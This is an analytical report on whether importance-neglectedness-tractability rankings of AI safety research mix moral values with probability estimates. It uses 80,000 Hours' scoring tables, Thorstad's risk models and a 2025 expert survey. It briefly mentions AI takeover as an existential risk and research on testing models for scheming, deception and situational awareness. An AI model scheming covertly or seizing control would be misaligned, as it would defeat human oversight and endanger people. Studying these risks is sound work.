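# Does ranking AI safety research by importance, neglectedness and tractability mix values with beliefs about risk?

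## The framework and the two questions asked of it

The importance, neglectedness and tractability framework, or three-factor framework, is a method for choosing which of the world's problems to work on. Charitable funders and career advisers use it to choose between options such as AI safety research (work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm) and pandemic preparation. A foundation that could fund only one of these would judge each problem on three factors. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do. Neglectedness is how few people and how little money already go to it. Tractability is how much of it extra resources would solve. Some writers say "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability.

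In *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours compares pandemics with AI on all three criteria. It ranks AI higher on importance because it thinks an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction is more likely than a biological one, though it grants that the AI risk is more speculative. It also ranks AI as more neglected. The United States alone spends an estimated $27 billion on biodefence in 2026, while 80,000 Hours' 2025 article *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* puts the number of people working on major AI risks at a few thousand. These figures are not directly comparable, since most biodefence money has little to do with the worst pandemics. Gregory Lewis, a contributor to the pandemics article, once put the quality-adjusted spending on those at about $1 billion a year. Pandemics rank higher on tractability because public health is an older and larger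 field whose experts agree more about what would help. But the size of that field also makes pandemics less neglected, so it raises their ranking on one criterion and lowers it on another. Overall, 80,000 Hours guesses that pandemics are somewhat less pressing than AI, but probably not massively so.

Funders differ on whether to group AI safety with biosecurity. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns about a quarter of the AI company OpenAI, put model safety and preparedness for biological threats into a single programme, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). EA Funds' new *Transformative AI Fund* currently supports biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI.

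### The formula

Holden Karnofsky devised the informal version of the framework around 2013, for the project that became the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Owen Cotton-Barratt made it quantitative in late 2014 while writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 80,000 Hours later published its own version, according to the reference entry *ITN framework*.

The informal version of the framework is a set of questions. The current wording is in *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) by Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $5 billion in grants since 2014. To judge importance, the funder asks how many individuals a problem affects, how deeply it affects them, and how much good a major breakthrough could do, including by reducing the risk of global catastrophe. The funder now gives importance more weight than it did a decade ago and tractability less. Its chief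 executive, Alexander Berger, explained in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that opportunities appear and disappear unexpectedly, and that causes which had looked intractable made surprising progress. An error in judging importance therefore misdirects more money than it would have a decade ago.

In the quantitative version, which 80,000 Hours sets out in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, each factor is a ratio:

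- Importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar (or extra person)

When one multiplies importance, neglectedness and tractability, "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator. Both cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar or per extra person.

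Suppose, using invented numbers, that solving a problem completely would save a million years of healthy life, or 10,000 years for each percentage point solved. Suppose also that doubling the resources would solve 5% of it, or 0.05 points for each 1% increase, and that the world spends $20 million a year on it, so one more dollar is an increase of 0.000005%. Multiplying these three figures gives 0.0025 healthy years per dollar, or $400 for each year of healthy life. If the world already spent $200 million and the other figures stayed the same, each healthy year would cost $4,000.

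The same relationship can be written in calculus. If G is the good that solving the whole problem would do, r is the resources already going to it, and s(r) is the share of the problem that those resources solve, then one more dollar is worth G × s′(r). Multiplying and dividing by r gives G × [r·s′(r)] × [1/r], which is importance times tractability times neglectedness. In practice, 80,000 Hours estimates tractability from a whole doubling of resources. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems* announced this definition, which replaced a qualitative score. 80,000 Hours also thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically. If so, the next dollar does about 1.4 times as much as the average dollar in the doubling, and the $400 above should be nearer $280.

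The algebra is an identity, so it holds whether the estimates are careful or careless. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* calls it an equation but says that "very few people actually try to solve the equation". The first ratio is the one that matters for this report's question, because most of the moral judgement is in the term "good done".

### Credence, stakes and moral weight

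For some problems, importance can almost be measured. According to the figures 80,000 Hours uses, cancer causes 8% of the world's ill-health and malaria 2.7%, and from these one can estimate what eliminating either disease would achieve. There are no such data for an AI catastrophe that has not happened, so scoring its importance requires combining a view about how likely it is with a view about how bad it would be.

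A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability. In a 2021 report, the researcher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. According to 80,000 Hours, the report's reviewers gave credences from 0.00002% to above 77%, a nearly four-million-fold difference.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed half the population would fall outside the definition if civilisation recovered. A takeover by AI systems could fall within it even if every human survived, because people would have permanently lost control of their future. "Global catastrophic risk" is a broader term, which Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, in a 2007 definition quoted by 80,000 Hours, apply to anything that might seriously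 damage human well-being worldwide. Credences can differ greatly depending on which term is used. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, subject experts and experienced forecasters estimated the odds of extreme events. The groups' median estimates for a biological disaster killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 were about 1% to 3%, while those for a biological disaster causing human extinction ranged from 0.002% to 1%.

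Stakes are how bad an outcome would be if it happened, according to a stated set of moral judgements. Extinction would kill roughly eight billion people, and someone who counts only them will put the stakes far lower than someone who also counts the future generations who would never live. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. An argument based on the value of the long-term future goes further and implies preventing them even if that requires extreme sacrifices from people now alive. Two people could disagree about which position is right while assigning the same probability to every catastrophe.

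The stakes depend on moral weight, or how much a given being, life or generation counts. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky compared a malaria charity that saved a year of human life for about $100 with campaigns that freed more than 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, the campaigns buy the equivalent of one year of hen life for a cent. Someone who values a hen's year as highly as a human's must conclude that the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If a human year counts for 10 to 100 times as much as a hen's, the campaigns still do 100 to 1,000 times as much good, and if hens do not suffer in a way that matters morally, the campaigns achieve nothing. In the current version of *Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving accepts that moral weights can reverse a ranking of causes without any new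 data.

Expected value combines credence and stakes. It is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of solving all of a problem scores the same as a certainty of solving 10% of it. For an existential risk, solving the whole problem means reducing its probability to zero, and the expected good of doing that is credence times stakes.

### Blending and feedback

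Suppose that one analyst puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 1 in 100 and counts the eight billion people alive today. Another puts it at 1 in 10,000 but includes future generations and counts 800 billion lives. Both calculate an expected loss of 80 million lives. If each publishes only that total, or a score based on it, they appear to agree, and a forecaster who could show that 1 in 100 is far too high would not know which analyst to correct.

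This is blending, which means reporting credence and stakes as one figure from which neither can be recovered. Multiplying them is harmless in itself, since any calculation of expected value requires it. An analyst who prints "1 in 100" and "eight billion" beside the total has not blended them. Funders sometimes show their inputs this way. Coefficient Giving states that it treats a dollar as worth 100 times more to someone with 100 times less income. That ratio is partly a moral choice and partly a claim about well-being, and a critic can substitute another and redo the calculation. 80,000 Hours is less open about the trade-offs in its scoring table, where it writes that its reasoning is "hard to make explicit".

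Values and beliefs about risk can also mix before anyone publishes anything. Karnofsky described a funder's outlook as a mixture of uncertainty about facts, morality and method, and thought the parts were sometimes very difficult to separate. Someone who has never separated them has no distinct belief about the risk to report.

Mixing values with beliefs about risk does more harm in some comparisons than in others. For comparing AI with pandemics, 80,000 Hours suggests that one might measure scale purely by the likelihood of extinction or something comparably bad. The stakes are then the same for both, so the importance ranking reflects only beliefs about how likely each catastrophe is, and anyone can dispute it on those grounds. No such shortcut exists for comparing AI with malaria, and a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell whether AI came first because the analyst thinks catastrophe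 is likely or because the analyst gives great weight to future people.

Feedback, by contrast, is a change in a credence caused by the priority given to the risk rather than by evidence about it. A foundation might start with a credence of 2% in an AI catastrophe and make AI its top priority because the stakes are so high. Five years later its staff put the figure at 10%. No finding or argument from those years accounts for the rise, and ranking the problem first has somehow changed what they believe.

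A rise on its own is weak evidence of feedback. Carlsmith's credence doubled, but AI also advanced quickly in those years. A group of superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) first gave a median of 0.3% for the catastrophe in Carlsmith's report, and their aggregate reached 1% after they had worked as a team and argued over the substance. That increase may reflect ordinary learning. Establishing feedback is much harder than showing a rise, because one would have to show that the priority caused the rise.

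Evidence of blending is therefore not evidence of feedback. An organisation might publish only a single opaque score while its private credence still rests solely on the evidence. Feedback can also occur without blending. A funder might publish credence and stakes in separate columns every year, and its credence might still rise gradually because the staff have built their careers on the problem. Blending does make feedback hard to detect, since outsiders cannot track changes in a credence they never see.

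Critics of AI safety rankings sometimes conflate the complaint that the probabilities are unexamined with the complaint that they are inflated. A probability that nobody has examined may be accurate or too low, and an inflated one may be published with its reasoning. Publishing the inputs addresses the lack of examination, but it will not lower an inflated figure that the whole staff sincerely believes. Correcting that would call for estimates from people with no stake in the ranking.

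Whether blending occurs is largely a question about formulas and documents, so formal analysis and published scorecards can come close to settling it. Feedback is a claim about causes in people's minds. Psychological experiments can show whether people judge an event more likely when its consequences are worse (the severity effect), though a laboratory task differs considerably from a funder's staff revising a forecast over several years. The charge against the framework includes the words "without good reason", and philosophical argument is relevant to them because some philosophers hold that the consequences of being wrong may properly affect what a person accepts as true. The written record of funders and advisers is relevant to both questions, since it shows whether they stated their credences separately and whether those credences changed after they had set their priorities.

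Expert surveys are the easiest of these to misread. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The organisers had chosen their subject experts from people already working on catastrophic risks. A gap like that could come from feedback, from a field that mostly attracts people who were already worried, or from experts knowing more than the forecasters do.

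## What an importance score is made of

For a harm that may never happen, importance is the credence p multiplied by the stakes S:

importance = p × S

A 10% risk with stakes of 1 scores 0.1, and so does a 0.1% risk with stakes of 100. As with the two analysts who both arrived at 80 million lives, a reader can't tell from the score alone which risk and stakes produced it.

This matters most to readers who trust an analyst's forecasts but don't share her ethics. Suppose a health ministry puts the stakes at 1 and wants to use the analyst's credence, which she did not publish. If her credence was 10%, the ministry's own score is also 0.1. If it was 0.1%, the ministry should score the problem at 0.001 and probably fund something else.

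The credence can itself have several parts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from the chance that people then avoid every permanent outcome. It adds a term for permanent outcomes that arrive without any catastrophe, such as people gradually handing over control. So a 10% credence in permanent disaster might mean a 10% chance of a catastrophe with no way back, or a 50% chance of one from which humanity recovers four times in five. Work on recovery looks valuable only in the second case.

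### Why grants do not reveal a credence

An outsider might try to infer a funder's credence from its grants. Economists do something similar when they offer someone bets and treat the odds she accepts as her probabilities. The difficulty is state-dependent utility, meaning that the value of an outcome, such as winning $100, depends on what else is true.

Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by a disease. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. With the policy, she gains $90,000 if he stays paralysed and loses $10,000 if he recovers. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, her indifference means she thinks recovery is nine times as likely as paralysis, a credence of 90%. But she would value money more if he recovered and they could enjoy it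 together. If a dollar is worth nine times as much to her if he recovers, the same indifference implies a credence of 50%. If it is worth 81 times as much, her credence in his recovery is only 10%.

Offering her more bets would not help. Her choices depend only on the product of probability and utility in each state of the world. Write μ(s) for her probability of state s and u(s) for the utility she gets there, and let μ′(s) be any other set of probabilities in which no state has zero chance. If one multiplies her utility in each state by μ(s)/μ′(s), then

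μ′(s) × [μ(s)/μ′(s)] × u(s) = μ(s) × u(s)

Every product is unchanged, so every choice is too. A complete record of her decisions fits both sets of probabilities equally well. Likewise, a funder with a high credence and modest stakes could approve and reject exactly the same proposals as one with a low credence and enormous stakes.

The usual remedy is to assume that the utility of an outcome does not depend on which state of the world occurs. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, admitted in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". The assumption is especially weak for human extinction, since money would then be worthless and no bet on extinction could pay out.

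Some theorists deny that this is a problem, because the products of credence and stakes are enough to predict someone's choices. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, replies that people often want to know someone's beliefs for other reasons. An investor may ask a property expert about future house prices to guide her own investment, without caring whether the expert will buy a house. A government that consults a funder about AI risk is in the same position. It needs the funder's credence separately because it will supply its own view of the stakes.

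Tsakas's solution is to ask about something in which the person has no stake. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial with a 50% chance of receiving a placebo. His wife cares whether he recovers, but once she knows whether he has, she does not care which pill he took, so her bets about the pill are a fair guide to her beliefs about it. Suppose those bets imply a 25% chance that he had the placebo if he recovers, and a 56.25% chance if he does not. The weighted average of these figures is the known 50% only if she gives him a 20% chance of recovering overall. She must then give him a 10% chance of recovering on the placebo, which is the chance she gave him before anyone mentioned a trial.

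The method might work for an AI disaster that people survive. It would not work for extinction, because half of the bets would be conditional on extinction and nobody would be left to settle them. A funder can instead state its credence, which is weaker evidence than a bet but likely the best that outsiders will get for extinction.

### The exchange rate in a scoring table

80,000 Hours has published a table for converting different kinds of benefit into an importance score from 0 to 16. Every two points represent a factor of ten. The scores are logarithms, so a user adds the scores for importance, neglectedness and tractability instead of multiplying the underlying quantities. These are the top five rows, without the two columns for economic benefits:

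| Score | Cut in extinction risk | Healthy years of life saved each year | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | (no figure) | Eliminate the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics |
| 14 | 1% | 1 billion | Eliminate extreme poverty |
| 12 | 0.1% | 100 million | Cure cancer |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10 million | Increase aid by a third and spend it on cash transfers |
| 8 | 0.001% | 1 million | Eliminate land use restrictions in major US cities |

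On 80,000 Hours' scale, AI safety scores 16 for importance if solving it would remove a 10% risk of extinction, and 14 if it would remove a 1% risk. The user's belief about the size of the risk therefore determines the score. 80,000 Hours made the moral judgement when it designed the scale, by deciding which amounts of different benefits count as equally important.

The row for 14 points equates a 1% cut in extinction risk with a billion healthy years of life a year. If 1% means one percentage point, removing a certainty of extinction would be worth a hundred times as much, or 100 billion healthy years a year. But the world's roughly eight billion people can live at most eight billion healthy years a year. On this scale, extinction is therefore 12.5 times as bad as losing every healthy year the present population could live. If 1% instead means a hundredth of the existing risk, and that risk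 is 10%, the ratio is ten times higher.

The figure of 100 billion counts more than the people now alive. Counting only them would value a one-point cut at 80 million healthy years a year, for a score of about 11.8, slightly below curing cancer. *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, by the 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd, offers the deliberately simple figure of a million future generations, one per century for 100 million years. Counting all of them in full would multiply the 80 million by a million, giving a score of nearly 24 on a scale that stops at 16. Choosing a multiplier of 1, 12.5 or a million is mostly a matter of deciding how much those generations matter, which no forecast of AI progress could settle.

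80,000 Hours calls the trade-offs between columns in its importance table "very sensitive to big worldview and value judgements", and mentions disagreements about well-being, future people and non-human animals. It invites readers with other values to define importance differently, and considers the table most robust for comparing problems within a single column. But it also tells users to score a problem in the column where its effect is largest. For AI that will usually be the extinction column, so comparing AI with global health means comparing across columns.

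The economic columns also contain moral weights. In the row for 14 points, $100 trillion of extra world output counts the same as $3 trillion of extra income for the poorest two billion people, so a dollar for the poor counts about 33 times as much. 80,000 Hours added the separate column for the poor when it revised the table, to reflect what *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems* calls the "higher humanitarian value" of growth in developing countries. The same revision lowered the score for growth in rich countries.

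These conversions can determine a ranking almost by themselves. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*, OmariZi asked why 80,000 Hours put AI above factory farming when its short summaries rated the two so similarly. 80,000 Hours replied that they did score alike on neglectedness and solvability, but that AI's scale was 100 to 1,000 times larger, mainly because of existential risk and other very long-term effects. That is a gap of four to six points. If the exchange rate above produced it, a reader who shares 80,000 Hours' beliefs about AI but gives future people no weight should divide the ratio by 12.5, which still leaves AI ahead by a factor of 8 to 80. If that reader also gives farmed animals more weight than 80,000 Hours did, that might close the rest of the gap.

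### How probability can enter twice

If importance is p × S, it already includes the probability of the catastrophe, so tractability should be the share of that risk that doubling resources would remove. Suppose the risk is 10% and doubling resources would lower it to 9%. That removes a tenth of the risk, so the benefit is 10% × S × 10%, or 1% of S, which matches the drop of one percentage point.

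An analyst can easily count the probability of extinction twice or leave it out. One who has already discounted importance by the 10% risk might enter tractability in percentage points, as 1%. This counts the probability twice and gives 0.1% of S, which is ten times too low. Another might base importance only on how bad extinction would be and enter 10% for tractability. This leaves the probability out and gives 10% of S, which is ten times too high. Both errors are a factor of 1/p, so they grow as the risk shrinks. For a risk of 0.1%, either error would be a thousandfold, or six points on the table.

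80,000 Hours gives double counting as one reason for replacing the informal questions with exact ratios. The ratios do prevent it if the user scores importance and tractability for the same problem. But she can still describe the problem one way when she thinks about how bad it is and another way when she thinks about what research could achieve.

Tractability also includes a credence, the chance that the work will succeed. Because the framework works with expected value, this chance belongs in the score, but it is rarely independent of p. People who think an AI catastrophe very likely often think so because they expect advanced AI to be very hard to control, and if they are right, extra research will achieve less. A pessimist might put the risk at 50% and expect a doubling of resources to remove a hundredth of it, while an optimist puts it at 5% and expects a doubling to remove a fifth.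 Doubling resources would then reduce the risk by half a percentage point on the pessimist's estimates and by one percentage point on the optimist's. If they agree about the stakes and current spending, the optimist should give the problem twice the priority, despite thinking catastrophe is a tenth as likely.

### Credences inside the stakes

The stakes depend on a forecast as well as on values, because how bad extinction would be depends partly on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this point with a simple model in *High risk, low reward*, building on earlier work by Toby Ord.

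Suppose that each century of human existence has the same value v, that the risk of extinction is a constant r per century, and that this century counts only if humanity survives it. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1−r)^i. Adding these chances together for every future century gives the expected number of centuries:

(1−r) + (1−r)² + (1−r)³ + … = (1−r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect four more centuries. At 1% it can expect 99, and at 0.1%, 999. Someone who thinks the world is very dangerous should therefore think there is less future to lose, unless she expects the danger to pass.

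Now suppose that some project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for the present century plus v(1−r)/r for the centuries after it, which comes to v/r. The value of the project is therefore

(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth the same amount whether the risk starts high or low. Halving it from 20% to 10% adds ten percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries. Halving it from 2% to 1% adds one point, but the future is worth fifty centuries, so both reductions are worth half a century. Removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century, whatever the risk was.

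In this model, multiplying a credence by fixed stakes gives the wrong answer, because the stakes fall as the credence rises. Two analysts with identical moral views can also report very different stakes because they disagree about what will happen in the twenty-third century.

In other versions of the model, reducing risk is also worth less if the pessimist is right. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth a hundred times more when the risk is 0.2% than when it is 20%. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, a 10% relative cut in this century's risk is worth 50 times the value of the present century at a risk of 0.2%, and half its value at 20%. If value grows with the square of the number, the figures are 49,950 and 4.5 times. Thorstad also considers a project that cuts the risk by a tenth in every future century. With constant value and a risk of 20%, this project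 is worth five-ninths of the value of a century.

A number used to score importance can also depend on an unstated forecast. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to establish the study of existential risk, calculated that if a billion people could live on Earth for a billion years, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad objects that this reduction refers to the total risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, a constant risk would have to be below about two in a million per century. Many people who rely on such calculations put this century's risk above 10%. If they are right, achieving Bostrom's reduction would require making the world tens of thousands of times safer for the whole billion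 years.

The main reply is that the risk will not stay constant. Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation with powerful new technology passes through a dangerous period and, if it survives, becomes much safer. Thorstad accepts that this "time of perils" hypothesis could make the stakes very large again. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the later risk is 0.01%, it is worth 160. However, the dangerous period must be short. If it lasts 20 centuries, the value falls from 160 centuries to 3, and if it lasts 50, to 0.1, because humanity would probably die out before reaching safety.

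Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Pessimists think that new technology makes the present dangerous, and future technology will be more powerful. Thorstad finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague to justify a drop in risk of several orders of magnitude. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that as societies grow richer, they care less about extra consumption and spend more on safety. Thorstad answers that risks from AI and engineered diseases come mainly from technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can add risks of its own. *High risk, low reward* does not address the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by placing civilisation under a single power able to manage every other risk.

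*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that AI poses a transition risk. Humanity may face the arrival of superintelligent AI only once, and if humanity survives, the danger may not return, whereas nuclear war remains possible for as long as the weapons exist. A benign superintelligence might also permanently suppress other threats. The essay suggests a credence of 5% or 10% that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

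Even a 5% chance that risk will fall makes a large difference. Suppose someone gives 5% credence to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% per century, and 95% to a constant risk of 20% per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about eight centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if they were certain that the risk was constant. With a credence of 0.5% it is worth about 0.9 centuries, and with 50% about 80. When a reader asked why the essay used 5% rather than one of those figures, its author replied that it was "just my subjective judgement", though 0.5% seemed too low. The reply to Thorstad seems right that a modest chance of lasting safety is enough to make the stakes large. But their size then depends on a guess that can change the result almost a hundredfold, or nearly four points on the 80,000 Hours table, with no change in anyone's values. *The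 Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, by Muñoz Morán, extends the model with changing risks and different patterns of growth, so that analysts can test how much the result depends on each assumption.

The stakes also depend on how good the future would be if humanity survived. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, divides the value of any action into two parts. The first is the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the expected value of the future if catastrophe is avoided. The second is the change in that expected value, multiplied by the new probability of avoiding catastrophe. In the paper's example, a world government would lower the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but make the future 5% worse through permanent authoritarian control. The first part is a gain of 1% of the future's value and the second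 is a loss of 5%, which leaves a net loss of 4%. An analyst who scored only the reduction in existential risk would have recommended the world government.

### Multiplying the two and reporting them separately

It still makes sense to multiply probability by stakes. A decision-maker who ignored stakes would treat a 1% chance of a power cut like a 1% chance of a famine. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* illustrates this with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, a particle collider that some people feared might destroy the Earth. One team of physicists published an upper limit on the chance of disaster of about two in 100 million over ten years. Even that small chance, multiplied by the six billion people then alive, allows for up to 120 expected deaths, and nobody would call an experiment safe if it was likely to kill even one person. By this measure,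 the probability would have to be far below 1.6 in ten billion before anyone could dismiss it.

A bare importance score leaves out the two inputs that the collider calculation shows beside its result. 80,000 Hours has at times supplied one of them by publishing a probability of AI catastrophe. It also once offered a quiz that let readers change the assumptions behind its scores. With the default settings, AI scored as over a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*.

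An estimate of the stakes contains forecasts as well as values, so reporting it separately from credence would still not be quite enough. To check an importance score for AI, a reader needs the probability of catastrophe, the moral weight given to future people, and the analyst's expectations about how long humanity would otherwise survive and how well it would live. If the stakes were given as a single figure, a critic of longtermist ethics and a critic of optimistic forecasting would dispute the same figure for unrelated reasons.

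The table below shows the most important problem, and its value in healthy years per year, under different combinations of credences and moral views. It compares preventing extinction from AI, eliminating extreme poverty and ending factory farming, and assumes that all three are equally neglected and tractable. Eliminating poverty is worth a billion healthy years per year, as in the 80,000 Hours table. Ending factory farming is worth five billion, an invented figure, to someone who counts farmed animals and nothing to anyone else. Extinction would lose eight billion healthy years per year if only present lives count, and 100 billion if future generations count at the 80,000 Hours exchange rate.

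| Credence in extinction from AI | Only people alive now count | People alive now and farmed animals count | People alive now and future generations count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | AI (1.6 billion) | Factory farming (5 billion) | AI (20 billion) |
| 2% | Extreme poverty (1 billion) | Factory farming (5 billion) | AI (2 billion) |
| 0.1% | Extreme poverty (1 billion) | Factory farming (5 billion) | Extreme poverty (1 billion) |

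Someone who counts only people alive now would rank AI first once their credence reaches 12.5%. The threshold is 62.5% for someone who also counts farmed animals, and 1% for someone who counts future generations. If all three had a credence of 2%, they would agree about the risk but each choose a different problem.

80,000 Hours describes similar reversals in words on its current list of pressing problems. Factory farming and global health would rank higher if it gave up its views on the speed and importance of advanced AI, its focus on catastrophic risks, its concern for future generations and its willingness to back uncertain bets. If it also stopped counting animals' interests, global health might come first. But someone who cared about neither animals nor future generations, and who still expected transformative AI by 2030, would plausibly keep AI and pandemics at the top because they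 threaten people alive today.

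## How published scorecards rank AI safety research

A funder who has chosen AI safety over malaria still has to choose between research areas, such as testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or developing hardware that stops thieves from copying a model. Several groups have published scorecards that rank such areas. Values affect these rankings less than they affect a comparison of AI with factory farming, since all of the research aims to reduce harm from AI. But those harms include both discrimination and extinction, which people weigh very differently.

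For any scorecard, a reader can check whether it gives the stakes and a probability of the harm, who did the scoring, and whether someone with other values could redo the ranking.

### The 2025 survey of 53 experts

*Expert Survey* (2025), by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, is a ranking published through the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They describe it as the first to quantify expert judgement across a comprehensive set of technical areas. They listed 105 areas in 20 categories and invited 515 researchers, starting with those who were first author on a paper that exemplified an area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people rated at least one area, making 546 assessments in total, or about five per area.

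Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The tractability statement was that about $10 million of extra investment over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

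Respondents did not rate neglectedness, but the tractability question partly covers it. An expert in a crowded field should give that field a lower tractability rating because $10 million would change little there.

These are some of the 76 areas that received enough ratings for a rank:

| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which capabilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
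| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 44 | Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
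| 45 | Building AI architectures that people can verify | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
| 76 | Analysing how training algorithms find solutions | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

The top score of 21.25 is an average importance of 5.00, from three raters, multiplied by an average tractability of 4.25, from four. If one of the three importance raters had answered "agree" instead of "strongly agree", the average importance would have been 4.67 and the score 19.83, which is third place. At least one person rated the area's tractability but not its importance. If that person had answered "neutral" on importance, the score would have been 19.13, level with tests of cyberattack capabilities in fourth place. Six of the top ten areas had only three or four importance raters. The sixth-placed area, with sixteen raters and little disagreement among them, is probably a safer choice for a funder than the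 first.

The shortlist of the 15 "most promising" areas also contains mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues describe it as limited to areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions, but two of the 15 scored below 4 on tractability. Research on safety in interactions between several AI systems scored 3.86, and research on how language models reason scored 3.50. Research on transparency and communication between AI systems met both cut-offs but is missing from the shortlist, as is research on "pluralistic value alignment", or designing AI to respect many people's differing values.

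### What multiplying agreement ratings leaves out

An agreement rating doesn't measure how much risk would be reduced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving area A would cut the risk of severe harm by 40% and solving area B would cut it by 4%. A respondent who considers both reductions significant might give A a 5 and B a 4. Suppose also that $10 million would solve 5% of A or 10% of B, and that the respondent rates their tractability 3 and 4. Multiplying the ratings gives A 15 and B 16, so B ranks higher. But the $10 million would reduce the risk by 2% if spent on A and by 0.4% if spent on B.

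The scale compresses differences because no area can score more than 25 times as high as another, and the top area actually scores about 4.6 times as high as the bottom one. But on the logarithmic 80,000 Hours table, problems can differ by a factor of thousands. An abstract of *Expert Survey* for the machine-learning conference ICML describes the result as a "data-driven ranking of their potential impact", but a product of agreement ratings can't support a claim that strong.

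One respondent may also answer "agree" because they are sure that an area would reduce the risk moderately, and another because they think it has a 60% chance of reducing the risk a great deal. Someone who expects AI to cause severe harm and someone who considers it very unlikely could both strongly agree that an area would cut the risk significantly, if both mean a proportional cut. Respondents never had to give a probability of severe harm, so readers can't tell from the importance ratings how likely they thought it was.

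If each point stood for a constant factor, as on the 80,000 Hours table, the two ratings should be added rather than multiplied. Adding them leaves the top ten almost unchanged but makes more difference further down. Access control rises from 44th place to joint 36th, because multiplication penalises an area for having one high rating and one low one.

The promise score alone also hides the difference between access control and verifiable architectures, which both score 13.06. The four people who rated access control thought it very important but doubted that $10 million in two years would achieve much. The twelve who rated verifiable architectures disagreed about both importance and tractability, with a standard deviation of more than 1.6 points on a scale from 1 to 5. A government able to spend $500 million on access control should probably ignore its rank. O'Brien and colleagues make this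 easy to see by printing both ratings, and they list important areas with low tractability separately for funders who have more money or patience.

### How the harm threshold settles a question of value

The definition of severe harm contains a moral judgement that respondents could not change. It treats 100 deaths as equivalent to $10 billion, which implies a value of $100 million per death at the threshold. It also puts an accident that kills 101 people in the same class as human extinction. Tests for cyberattack capabilities and tests for scheming (an AI system's covert pursuit of its own goals) both reached the top five, but a reader who cares mainly about extinction cannot tell which of them respondents thought would do more to prevent it. The definition could also exclude mass surveillance, which could harm millions of people without killing 100 of them or costing $10 billion.

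O'Brien and colleagues defend the threshold as concrete and accessible to experts from different backgrounds, and compare it with the numerical safety goals that nuclear regulators use. A shared threshold also lets respondents who disagree about ethics answer the same factual question. If each respondent had applied their own idea of severe harm, a high rating might have reflected unusual moral views. These ratings are therefore probably closer to beliefs about the world than a typical importance score is. But values can still affect them, because "risk" can mean either the probability of passing the threshold or the total expected harm, and a respondent who read it the second way would give higher ratings to work against the worst outcomes.

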